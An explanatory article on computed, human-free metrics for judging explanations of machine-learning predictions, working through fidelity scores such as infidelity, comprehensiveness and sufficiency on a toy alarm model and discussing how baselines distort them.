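# Functionality-grounded metrics for evaluating AI explanations: what they measure and how they are classified

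## What it means to evaluate an explanation without human subjects

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into a prediction. It might label a photograph "bird" or estimate the risk of default from a loan application. Large models perform so many operations on so many fitted numbers that nobody can find the reasons for a prediction by inspecting the function. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give those reasons in a form people can follow. An explanation here is information about why a model made a prediction or how it behaves in general. Functionality-grounded metrics score explanations by computation alone. A program takes the explanation, usually with the model and the input, applies a formal definition of a desirable property, and returns a number.

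Explanations come in several forms. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications that proposed such metrics, sort them into five types. A model that refuses loans can illustrate each one:

- A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one prediction: debt 0.5, income 0.3, age 0.
- An example explanation answers with another input. The best-known kind is the counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input that would have received a different prediction: the same application with €4,000 less debt, which the model would have approved.
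- A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the complex one: a decision tree with three questions that reproduces most of the refusals.
- A concept explanation works with a higher-level property found in the model's internal layers: "unstable employment" raised the risk, although no single column of the application records it.
- A natural language explanation is text: "The application failed because the debts are high for this income."

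The types of explanation overlap. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear surrogate around a single input and presents its coefficients as feature attributions. The word "explanation" is also ambiguous, since most authors use it for both the procedure and its output. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish the two and call the output the "explanans". This distinction matters when reading results because a metric nearly always scores outputs, and judging the method requires pooling many of them.

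### Tests with people and tests without

The usual classification of evaluation methods comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged explanations by "you'll know it when you see it", and they classified the alternatives by who takes part and what the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose, then doctors make diagnoses with them, and the researcher measures how well they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. This kind of evaluation gives strong evidence, but it is expensive.

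Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the output to change. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) ran a test of this sort with 52 online participants, who read about three men earning money based on the highest number of quiz questions any one of them got right. The first man answered five correctly, the second four and the third none, so the group received $5. The participants divided the credit among the men, and Lundberg and Lee compared the most common division with those that several attribution methods produced.

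Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without involving human subjects. For example, a metric might count the features an explanation mentions, on the assumption that fewer is better. This approach is attractive because even a small study with human subjects takes time, money and the approval of an ethics board.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once studies with people have validated the class of model or the quantity being scored, so it does not simply replace the other two kinds of evaluation. They add that it may also suit a method that is not yet mature, or a situation in which experiments on human subjects would be unethical. Their examples assume earlier validation: showing that a new method gives sparser models counts in its favour only if earlier experiments have established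 that sparsity is desirable. Claims should also match the kind of evaluation used. Computed scores alone can support a claim that a method improves those scores, but not that it will help doctors make better decisions.

The name has two spellings, which mean the same thing. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote "functionally-grounded". *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) already uses "functionality-grounded", as do Dembinsky and colleagues, who also tend to group both kinds of test with people under "human-grounded".

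Practice falls far short of the first condition. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. It found that 56% claimed to test fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model actually does, and 11% included a user study. The counts are rough, since the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers, but errors of that size could not account for the gap. A paper may rely on a metric that others have validated, but Moshkovitz and colleagues think this seldom happens, and that researchers often optimise a score without checking whether it tracks usefulness in any application. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which correctness scores alone were an insufficient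 guide to what people understood. People who use explanations at work also seem unsure how to evaluate them. Among 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 35.3% used quantitative metrics and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

One recent approach is hard to classify because it uses neither human subjects nor a formal definition of quality. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published user studies, replacing the participants with multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text. They checked whether 14 such models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as the people had. In one of the original studies, 70 healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a model. On that task, 12 of the 14 language models leaned towards the human ranking, but the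 confidence interval excluded a correlation of zero for only five. This kind of test is better described as a forecast of a human-grounded result, and Kenny and colleagues recommend it as a complement to user testing.

### Why looking at an explanation is not enough

Besides cost, another reason to want a computed score is that even experts cannot settle some questions by inspecting an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that an image model labels "bird". Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in the network's later layers, explains the prediction with a heatmap, a feature attribution in which colour marks the regions that mattered most.

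Suppose a heatmap highlights the branches beside a bird. The model may rely on branches, because most birds in its training photographs were sitting on them, in which case the heatmap has exposed a real fault. Or the model may rely on the bird, as it should, and the heatmap is wrong. The heatmap looks the same in both cases. A heatmap that highlights the bird is no more reliable, because a model that relies on branches could produce it too if the explanation method tends to highlight whatever object stands out. The model can be sound or flawed, and the explanation can be true or false. A viewer who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four combinations, when the model is sound and the explanation is true. In the other three, the viewer may discard a model that works or, worse, trust one that does not.

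Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, trace the problem to the fact that an onlooker compares the heatmap with the image and the label, but not with the model. Confirmation bias then leads people to credit an explanation for showing what a person would have pointed to. The textbook's example is the paper that introduced integrated gradients, another attribution method. That paper counted it in the method's favour that a translation model's output "und" drew its attribution mostly from the English "and". The pairing makes sense to anyone who knows both languages, but human intuition about translation is no evidence of how the model arrived at "und".

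Unlike the onlooker, a program can run the model again with the branches greyed out and record whether the score for "bird" falls. A deliberate change to the input, made to see how the output or the explanation responds, is called a perturbation. A large fall in the score would suggest that the odd heatmap was right. This inference has weaknesses, since a photograph with a grey patch is itself an unusual input, and there is no known correct explanation to check it against. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who already had the true explanation of a model would not need a method for finding one.

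Some computed metrics stand in for human judgement and others measure something people cannot judge directly, and the demand for prior validation with people applies more strongly to the first kind. Counting the features in an explanation replaces a judgement that people could make themselves, so the count is only as useful as the evidence that it matches their judgement. A perturbation test of fidelity measures a relation between an explanation and a model, which people could not rate by eye. For such tests, studies with people come later, to find out whether fidelity helps anyone. Mucsányi and colleagues would still accept computed tests only alongside human ones, because they hold that explanations exist for people.

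Much of the confusion in this area comes from running three questions together:

- Is the model accurate? To find out, one compares its predictions with known answers, and explanations play no part.
- Is the explanation true to the model? This is the question of fidelity, and the accuracy of the model is irrelevant to it.
- Does the explanation help a person? That depends on who the person is and what they are trying to do.

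Whether a model is good, whether an explanation describes it faithfully, and whether the explanation is useful are separate questions. A model that identifies birds by their branches is a poor model, but a heatmap that reveals this is a good explanation and useful to an engineer. A counterfactual may describe a lender's model perfectly but be useless to a refused applicant if the only change it offers is being ten years younger; Moshkovitz and colleagues use changes to age as their example of faithful but useless advice. A text explanation can satisfy its reader and still misreport the model. Plausibility, the degree to which an explanation matches what people expect or the reasons they would have given, answers none of the three questions, although it is easily mistaken for an answer to all of them. Computed metrics exist for plausibility, fidelity and other properties such as brevity and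 stability, so a high score means little unless one knows which property it measures.

### An example model and two explanations of it

The function f(x1, x2, x3) = max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3 is small enough to work through by hand, and it contains redundancy, a common source of trouble for explanations. It works like an alarm in which x1 and x2 are smoke detectors that add 1 point if either or both are on, and x3 is a heat sensor that adds 0.4. At the input (1, 1, 1), all three are on and the output is 1.4.

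Measuring a feature's contribution requires deciding what its absence would look like. The value that replaces a removed feature is called the baseline. Here the baseline is 0, which represents a silent sensor, and the output is 0 when every sensor is silent. That choice is natural for an alarm, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the choice of baseline can be somewhat arbitrary in general and heavily influences the result.

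Explanation A consists of Shapley values, which come from game theory. Chen and colleagues introduce them with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work, and which has to pay each one according to contribution. Let the employees arrive one at a time, credit each with the rise in profit at the moment of arrival, and average the credits over every possible order of arrival. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit. Three features can arrive in six orders:

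| Order of arrival | x1 adds | x2 adds | x3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first smoke detector in an order adds 1, and the second adds nothing because the maximum is already 1. Each comes before the other in half the orders, so each adds 0.5 on average. The heat sensor always adds 0.4, so A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

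Chen and colleagues' formula gives the same values using groups of features instead of orders. A feature's Shapley value is the weighted sum of what it adds to each group S of the other features, where the weight is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! and n is the total number of features. x1 adds 1 to the empty group, which has weight 1/3, and 1 to the group containing only x3, which has weight 1/6. It adds nothing to the other groups, so its Shapley value is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

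Explanation B starts from the full input, removes one feature at a time while the others stay, and records how far the output falls:

- without x1: f(1, 1, 1) − f(0, 1, 1) = 1.4 − 1.4 = 0
- without x2: f(1, 1, 1) − f(1, 0, 1) = 1.4 − 1.4 = 0
- without x3: f(1, 1, 1) − f(1, 1, 0) = 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4

So B = (0, 0, 0.4). This procedure is called occlusion or leave-one-out. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) places it in the same framework as the methods based on Shapley values. In that framework, A and B remove features in the same way and measure the same output, and they differ only in how they turn the results into one number per feature.

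*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) shows that the leave-one-out value is only one part of the Shapley value, the credit a feature gets when it is added last. In the table, x1 is added last in two of the six orders and gets no credit in either; all its credit in A comes from orders in which it is added before x2. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider this a flaw in leave-one-out, because when two inputs play the same critical role and only one is necessary, it gives both a value of zero even though both matter.

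Untrained people may well agree with them. The story of the three men also depends on a maximum, and its Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, whereas leave-one-out would credit the first man with $1 and the others with nothing. Lundberg and Lee found that their participants' division of the money matched Shapley values much more closely than the output of LIME or of DeepLIFT, a third attribution method, though they did not test leave-one-out itself. This result is evidence about plausibility, and every number in B is still an exact measure of what f does when one sensor goes silent. B is therefore the right information for somebody who wants to know whether the alarm will still work if a single smoke detector fails.

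## Whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour

Fidelity, the match between an explanation and the model, is also called faithfulness or, in some papers, correctness. Researchers have devised more metrics for it than for any other property. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the published metrics into 41 groups, of which 18 address fidelity directly and three more do so in part. The best-known fidelity metrics use perturbations and check whether the explanation fits the resulting change in the output.

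### Correctness, completeness and plausibility

An explanation is correct if the features it names matter to the prediction, and complete if it leaves out nothing the prediction needs. Tests check correctness by removing the named features to see whether the output changes (necessity), and completeness by keeping only those features to see whether the output stays the same (sufficiency). For the alarm, an explanation that names only the heat sensor x3 is correct, because switching off x3 lowers the output by 0.4, but it is far from complete, because x3 alone produces only 0.4 of the 1.4. An explanation that names x1 and x3 is complete, because those two sensors alone produce the full 1.4. Yet x1 is not necessary, since the output stays at 1.4 without it as long as x2 is on.

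Some earlier reviews list correctness and completeness as separate properties, while Dembinsky and colleagues put both under fidelity. A practical reason for merging them is that one procedure tests both. The program ranks the features by importance and removes them one at a time. Removing the most important features first tests correctness, since the output should drop sharply early on. Removing the least important first tests completeness, since the output should stay close to its original value until near the end. The program can also run the completeness test by adding the most important features first to a blank input, because this produces the same partial inputs. However, an explanation can score well on one property and badly on the other, and a single average hides the difference. In this field, "completeness" is also the name of an axiom about what attributions must add up to.

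Plausibility, the match with people's expectations, can be high when fidelity is close to zero. An example comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. In one dataset, the model reads full reports of clinical trials and decides whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words by attention, the weights with which the network combines its internal representations of the text. This ranking scored 0.506 for agreement with the human markings, where 1 is a perfect match and a random ranking scored 0.014. But deleting the top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence no more than deleting random words did. A ranking by gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each word's representation,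 scored only 0.016 for agreement, but deleting its top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.046 on average. That effect is still small, and the model was poor at this task.

An attribution also doesn't specify how to read it. A reader can treat its numbers as predictions of how far the output will fall when features are removed. A reader can also treat the top-ranked features as the ones the output depends on, or as ones that are enough to produce it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) groups fidelity metrics along these lines.

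In the formulas below, S is a set of features, and f(x without S) is the model's output when the features in S take their baseline values and the others stay as they are. f(S alone) is the output when only the features in S keep their values and the others take their baseline values. Every score below depends on the baseline, which for the alarm is a silent sensor.

### Reading the numbers as predictions

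If x1 has an attribution of 0.5, a natural reading is that the output will fall by 0.5 when x1 goes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn this reading into a score called infidelity:

infidelity = average over I of ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is a perturbation, which lists the amount subtracted from each feature. I·φ is the sum of each attribution multiplied by the amount subtracted from its feature. This is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. The program draws many perturbations and averages the squared differences between the two, so a lower score is better and 0 is perfect.

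In the alarm every sensor stands at 1, so silencing it subtracts exactly 1. The predicted fall is then just the sum of the attributions of the silenced sensors:

| Sensors silenced | Actual fall | Fall predicted by A | Fall predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x1 and x2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

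When one sensor is removed at a time, B makes no errors and has an infidelity of 0. A is wrong by 0.5 twice, so its infidelity is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0²)/3 = 0.167. When two sensors are removed at a time, A again has two errors of 0.5 and scores 0.167. B has one error of 1, because it predicts no change when both smoke detectors are removed and the output actually falls by 1. Its infidelity is (1² + 0² + 0²)/3 = 0.333. B is therefore the better explanation when sensors are removed singly, and A is better when they are removed in pairs.

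Yeh and colleagues prove two results that account for this reversal. If the program removes one feature at a time, occlusion, the method behind B, gives the lowest possible infidelity. If the program draws sets of features from a particular distribution, Shapley values, which are A's numbers, give the lowest. With three features, that distribution puts equal weight on every single feature and every pair, and over those six removals A and B tie at 0.167. Removing all three sensors, which the formula gives unlimited weight, breaks the tie. The output then falls by 1.4, which equals the sum of A's numbers, while B's add up to only 0.4.

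Yeh and colleagues also show that for vanishingly small changes to single features, the optimal explanation is the gradient. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best. They present this as a strength, since one formula covers many existing methods and new perturbations lead to new methods. For images, they propose removing square patches, because the neighbours of a single missing pixel carry nearly the same information. But it also means that researchers who compare explanation methods by infidelity need to justify their perturbations before anyone looks at the scores.

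Differences in units can also make comparisons misleading. Infidelity multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so the attribution should be an effect per unit. Suppose a feature has the value 5, its baseline is 0, and removing it lowers the output by 10. The attribution that scores best on infidelity is 2, whereas occlusion gives 10. Yeh and colleagues warn that these two kinds of attribution capture different things and that researchers should compare them separately. The problem does not arise in the alarm example, because every change has size 1.

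A looser test asks only whether larger predicted falls go with larger actual falls. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation this way:

faithfulness correlation = correlation, over sets S of a fixed size, between the sum of the attributions in S and f(x) − f(x without S)

The result lies between −1 and +1, and higher is better. The table above has the numbers needed to calculate it. For single sensors, the actual falls are 0, 0 and 0.4. B's numbers match these exactly, so B scores +1. A's numbers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which are lowest where the actual fall is highest, so A scores −1. For pairs, the actual falls are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. A's sums are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, which give a score of +1, and B's sums are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, which give −1.

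A's score of −1 for single sensors rests on a difference of 0.1 between two attributions. x1 and x2 play identical roles, so each column contains only two distinct values, and a correlation between such columns must be +1 or −1. If the heat sensor added 0.6 to the output instead of 0.4, A would become (0.5, 0.5, 0.6). Its score for single sensors would rise from −1 to +1, and its score for pairs would fall from +1 to −1, although nothing about the smoke detectors had changed. The effect is less extreme in models with many features, but the score still depends on the order and spacing of the attributions and ignores their scale. Multiplying B by ten gives (0, 0, 4), which predicts a fall of 4 in an output of 1.4. Its correlation for single sensors is still +1, while its infidelity rises from 0 to 4.32.

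The program cannot try every set of features in a real input. An input with 100 features has more than 17 trillion sets of ten. Bhatt and colleagues therefore sample sets at random and concede that the estimate may be inaccurate.

A metric can favour an explanation method to which it is closely related. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, a version of Shapley values and feature ablation on 32 datasets. One of its metrics, the faithfulness estimate, compares attributions with the changes in prediction caused by perturbing features, and also runs from −1 to +1. Feature ablation is the procedure that produced B, so it gets a perfect score by construction, just as B does, whenever such a metric removes single features and uses the same baseline. In that case, a high score only checks the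 arithmetic and is no reason to prefer ablation to other methods.

### Removing the features that the explanation names

Many users look only at the top of the ranking. If the named features are the ones on which the output depends, then removing them should make the output fall. DeYoung and colleagues call the size of this fall comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

R is the set of features that the explanation names, and f is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Higher values are better, and a negative value means that this probability rose when the named features were removed. The formula needs a definite set, so for an attribution the program uses the k features with the highest values as R.

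With k = 2, A's top sensors are x1 and x2. Silencing both leaves an output of 0.4, so A's comprehensiveness is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. B's top sensors are x3 and, since x1 and x2 tie at zero, one of the two smoke detectors, say x1. Silencing x3 and x1 leaves x2 on and an output of 1.0, so B scores 0.4, well below A. The rule puts B at a slight disadvantage because it includes a sensor to which B assigns no importance.

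The value of k must be fixed in advance, because an explanation that named every feature would produce the largest possible fall but be uninformative. DeYoung and colleagues set k for each dataset to the average length of the passages that people had marked. Because this choice is somewhat arbitrary, they also average the score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

The idea of following the ranking step by step is older and comes from work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, built on a test by Bach and colleagues, known as pixel flipping, in which a program flips black-and-white pixels to their opposite value. The version by Samek and colleagues works on any image and removes whole regions, the most relevant first. After each step the program records the output, which gives a curve. A good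 heatmap produces a steep early drop, and the summary score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [f(x) − f(x after k removals)]

L is the number of steps, and the final score is the average over all images. A higher score is better. For the alarm, A's order of removal is x1, x2, x3, and the outputs from start to finish are 1.4, 1.4, 0.4 and 0. The falls from the starting output are 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.4, so the AOPC over three steps is 2.4/4 = 0.60. B's order is x3, x1, x2. Its outputs are 1.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 0, and its AOPC is 2.2/4 = 0.55. If the program had stopped after one step, the ranking would have been reversed, with A scoring 0 and B 0.2.

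Samek and colleagues replaced regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections and compared three kinds of heatmap with a random order of removal. The random order is essential because a raw AOPC has no natural scale. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer, scored best on all three collections. Heatmaps made from gradients did worse than the random order on one. The heatmaps beat the random order by much less in cluttered scenes than in pictures of single objects, which Samek and colleagues explain by noting that clutter contains evidence for the class almost everywhere. A low AOPC may therefore be due to the picture rather than the heatmap.

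Deletion curves present the same information, but lower scores are better. The program again removes features in order of importance, and the score is the area under the curve of the remaining output. Shanklin and colleagues trace deletion curves and the accompanying insertion curves to Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018). Taking the area as the average height of the curve, A scores 0.83 and B 0.90, so A again does better. Confusing the area over the curve with the area under it reverses the ranking of methods. Pereira and colleagues use a relative of the deletion curve called selectivity, for which lower is also better. Their software had implemented it only for images, so they reshaped each row of a table to let the program treat its columns as pixels.

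The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, disturbs the top features at random and does not delete them. Shanklin and colleagues give its formula for a fixed k as

PGI = average over x′ of | f(x) − f(x′) |

where x′ is the input with random noise added to the top k features. Higher is better, and the published version summarises the result over a range of k. Because of the absolute value, a rise in the output counts as much as a fall, whereas in comprehensiveness the two cancel out.

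The amount of noise can determine whether A or B scores higher. Sensors that are either on or off can't be changed by small amounts, so suppose that each disturbed sensor switches off with probability p. For k = 2, disturbing x1 and x2 changes the output only if both switch off, so A's PGI is p². Disturbing x3 and x1 changes the output by 0.4 whenever x3 switches off, so B's PGI is 0.4p. At p = 0.5, A leads by 0.25 to 0.20. At p = 0.3, B leads by 0.12 to 0.09. When p is small, the two smoke detectors rarely switch off together, so they look unimportant.

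### Keeping only the features that the explanation names

A doctor who reads a highlighted passage instead of the whole report needs the passage to be enough. DeYoung and colleagues measure this with sufficiency:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

The name "sufficiency" is misleading because the formula measures how much of the output is missing, so lower is better. If the named features reproduce the whole output, the score is 0. With k = 2, A's top two features are x1 and x2, which produce 1.0 of the full 1.4, so its sufficiency is 0.4. B's are x3 and x1, which produce the full 1.4, so its sufficiency is 0. Sufficiency therefore ranks B above A, the reverse of the comprehensiveness ranking, even though the explanations and the number of features are the same.

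Changing k reverses both results:

| Features named | Comprehensiveness of A | Comprehensiveness of B | Sufficiency of A | Sufficiency of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

If each explanation may name only one sensor, A names a smoke detector and B names the heat sensor. Removing the smoke detector changes nothing, because the other one takes over, but on its own it produces 1.0 of the 1.4. Removing the heat sensor lowers the output by 0.4, and on its own it produces 0.4. B therefore scores higher than A on comprehensiveness and lower on sufficiency. If each explanation may name two sensors, both rankings reverse.

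An insertion curve measures sufficiency at every step of the ranking. The program starts from an empty input, which for images is a blurred copy, and restores features in order of importance. The score is the area under the curve, and higher is better because a good ranking recovers the output early. With A's ranking, the program restores x1, x2 and x3 in that order, and the output goes from 0 to 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4. With B's, it restores x3, x1 and x2, and the output goes from 0 to 0.4, 1.4 and 1.4. The average heights of the curves are 0.90 for A and 0.83 for B. A scores higher even though B has the better sufficiency at k = 2, because A's lead after one feature is larger than B's lead after two.

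The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula as PGI but applies the noise to the features outside the top k. If the top k features are enough to determine the prediction, disturbing the rest should not change it, so lower is better. At k = 2, the only sensor left out is x3 for A and x2 for B. With the random silencing used above, A's PGU is 0.4p and B's is 0, so B scores better at every level of disturbance.

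These scores all treat the output as a quantity, but often people care only about the decision. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that check whether the predicted class changes. An explanation earns a comprehensiveness point if removing the features it names changes the prediction, and a sufficiency point if keeping only those features leaves the prediction the same, so higher is better for both. Suppose the alarm rings at an output of 1 or more, and each explanation names two sensors. Removing A's two lowers the output to 0.4 and the alarm stops, so A earns the comprehensiveness point. Removing B's two leaves the output at 1.0 and the alarm still rings, so B does not. Either pair can make the alarm ring by itself, so the explanations tie on sufficiency. B did better on the original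 sufficiency measure only because of the heat sensor's 0.4, which doesn't affect whether the alarm rings.

In some models, one component selects a snippet of the text and a separate component makes the prediction from that snippet alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such explanations as faithful by construction and score them only for agreement with people. This design guarantees that the final prediction does not depend on words the second component never received, but it does not explain how the first component chose the snippet.

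### Why A and B keep changing places

All these reversals occur because x1 and x2 can stand in for each other. Either is enough for a full point, so neither is necessary while the other is on, but the point is lost if both are off. Whether x1 is important therefore depends on the situation considered. Its failure alone changes nothing while x2 is on, but x1 matters when both detectors fail or when it is the only one on. B's numbers measure the effect of x1 failing alone, while A's average its effect over all the situations in which it might join the other sensors.

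The conflict arises because the smoke detectors overlap. If the alarm instead computed x1 + x2 + 0.4·x3, Shapley values and occlusion would both give (1, 1, 0.4), which would predict the effect of every removal exactly. With the maximum in the formula, no list of three numbers can do this. Predicting single failures correctly requires (0, 0, 0.4), but predicting the failure of both smoke detectors requires the numbers for x1 and x2 to add up to 1. The problem is the format, because an attribution gives one number per feature while the model's behaviour here depends on combinations of features. A better explanation method that kept this format could only move the errors to different removals.

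This kind of redundancy is common. A hostile film review contains several statements that the film is bad, and a photograph of a kitchen contains a stove, a sink and a fridge. The ERASER results also contain reversals like those seen with A and B. On five of the seven datasets, ranking the words by gradients gave better comprehensiveness but worse sufficiency than ranking them by attention. The differences in sufficiency were tiny, at most 0.015, and may be noise. LIME did better than both rankings on both measures on six of the seven datasets, so one explanation can also be better than others on both measures.

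Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, argue that every attribution relies on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the prediction with. They conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, and that researchers should report the assumptions along with the heatmap. Fidelity scores also need their assumptions reported. A faithfulness correlation of −1 means little without the size of the sets removed, as does a comprehensiveness score without k. Someone planning for single failures of the alarm should choose a metric that removes one sensor at a time, while an investigator who wants to know what could have set it off needs a test of what each sensor can do alone.

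## The problem of removing a feature

Every removal test needs a baseline, because most models cannot run with part of their input missing. A silent sensor is an obvious choice for the alarm, but photographs have no obvious equivalent, and researchers use many replacements:

| Replacement | What the program puts in | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The number 0, often a black patch | Black can itself be evidence, and blacking out a black object changes nothing |
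| Mean | The feature's average over the dataset | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same region | Coarse shapes and colours survive |
| Noise | Random numbers | The speckle resembles no real texture |
| Sampled values | The same region of a random training image | The patch is realistic but may clash with the rest or show another object |
| Inpainting | A guess based on the surrounding pixels | The guess may restore what the program meant to remove |

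### How the baseline changes the scores

If each of the alarm's sensors is on half the time, its mean is 0.5, which can serve as the baseline. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the named features are removed, and here each explanation names two. A names x1 and x2, and setting them to 0.5 gives an output of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, a fall of 0.5. B names x3 and x1, and setting them to 0.5 gives 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, a fall of 0.2. With a baseline of 0, the scores were 1.0 and 0.4. A still scores higher than B, but both scores have halved because each sensor's value changes by half as much. With a baseline of 0.7, A would score only 0.3, less than B scored with a baseline of 0. Scores under different baselines are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and input.

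In other models, the way a feature is removed also changes the ranking. Suppose a model computes 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 10, so b looks more important. Adding the same random noise to each feature changes the output three times as much for a as for b, so a looks more important. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. Occlusion and integrated gradients get the best deletion scores when features are replaced with zero, while added noise favours the plain gradient. They also ranked more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a standard image network, using over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking depended heavily on the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that makes a preferred method look good. Zero is still a common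 choice. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), for example, tests its new explanation method by setting image patches to zero one at a time.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

No sensor in the alarm's data is ever half-on. The formula still gives a sensible output for a half-on sensor, but a model learned from data may not, because training shapes its behaviour only on inputs like those in the training data. Replacing parts of a photograph with grey may lower the network's score for "bird" because the bird is gone, or because the network behaves erratically on pictures with grey patches.

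Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a constant average value. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. By this comparison, lost information explains about 13 percentage points of the fall, and the original network's unfamiliarity with altered images explains about 63. The split is rough, since the new networks may have learned to use the remaining pixels in ways the original could not.

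Unnatural inputs created by removing features can also reverse a comparison between explanations. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) masked pixels for the image network VGG-16, once in the order given by Grad-CAM and once in random order. The random order lowered the network's accuracy faster, so it would count as the better explanation under the usual interpretation of the test. This is likely because masking scattered pixels disturbs the whole image, whereas Grad-CAM's top pixels form one compact region.

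A good baseline should remove information while keeping the input close to ordinary data. Picard and colleagues measured closeness by the distance, in the network's internal representation, to the nearest ordinary image. None of the existing baselines they tested did well on both counts, because those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Insertion rankings changed much less across 11 baselines, but this stability doesn't show that insertion scores are reliable. An insertion curve starts from a fully replaced image, and 80% of its score builds up while the images are still far from ordinary. Picard and colleagues conclude that the score favours whichever method gets the image back to normal in the fewest steps. Their own baseline is an image optimised to produce zeros in the network's second-to-last layer. It improves the trade-off, but a separate baseline has to be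 made for each model.

### When two features always agree

Now suppose that the two smoke detectors hang side by side, so that x1 equals x2 in every recorded case. The input (0, 1, 1), with one detector silent and the other on, never occurs. A program that removes x1 alone has two options:

- It can ignore x2 and set x1 to 0, or draw a value for x1 from the data at large. This breaks the link between the detectors and can produce the impossible input.
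- It can draw x1 from the cases that match the remaining sensors. Since x2 is 1, x1 will be 1 as well, and nothing changes.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, call these marginal and conditional replacement. Conditional replacement measures the information lost when x1 is missing, which is zero here because x2 supplies the same information. Marginal replacement measures how the function responds to x1, which the data don't determine. The formulas max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3 and x1 + 0.4·x3 agree on every recorded case, but silencing x1 alone leaves the first unchanged and lowers the second by 1.

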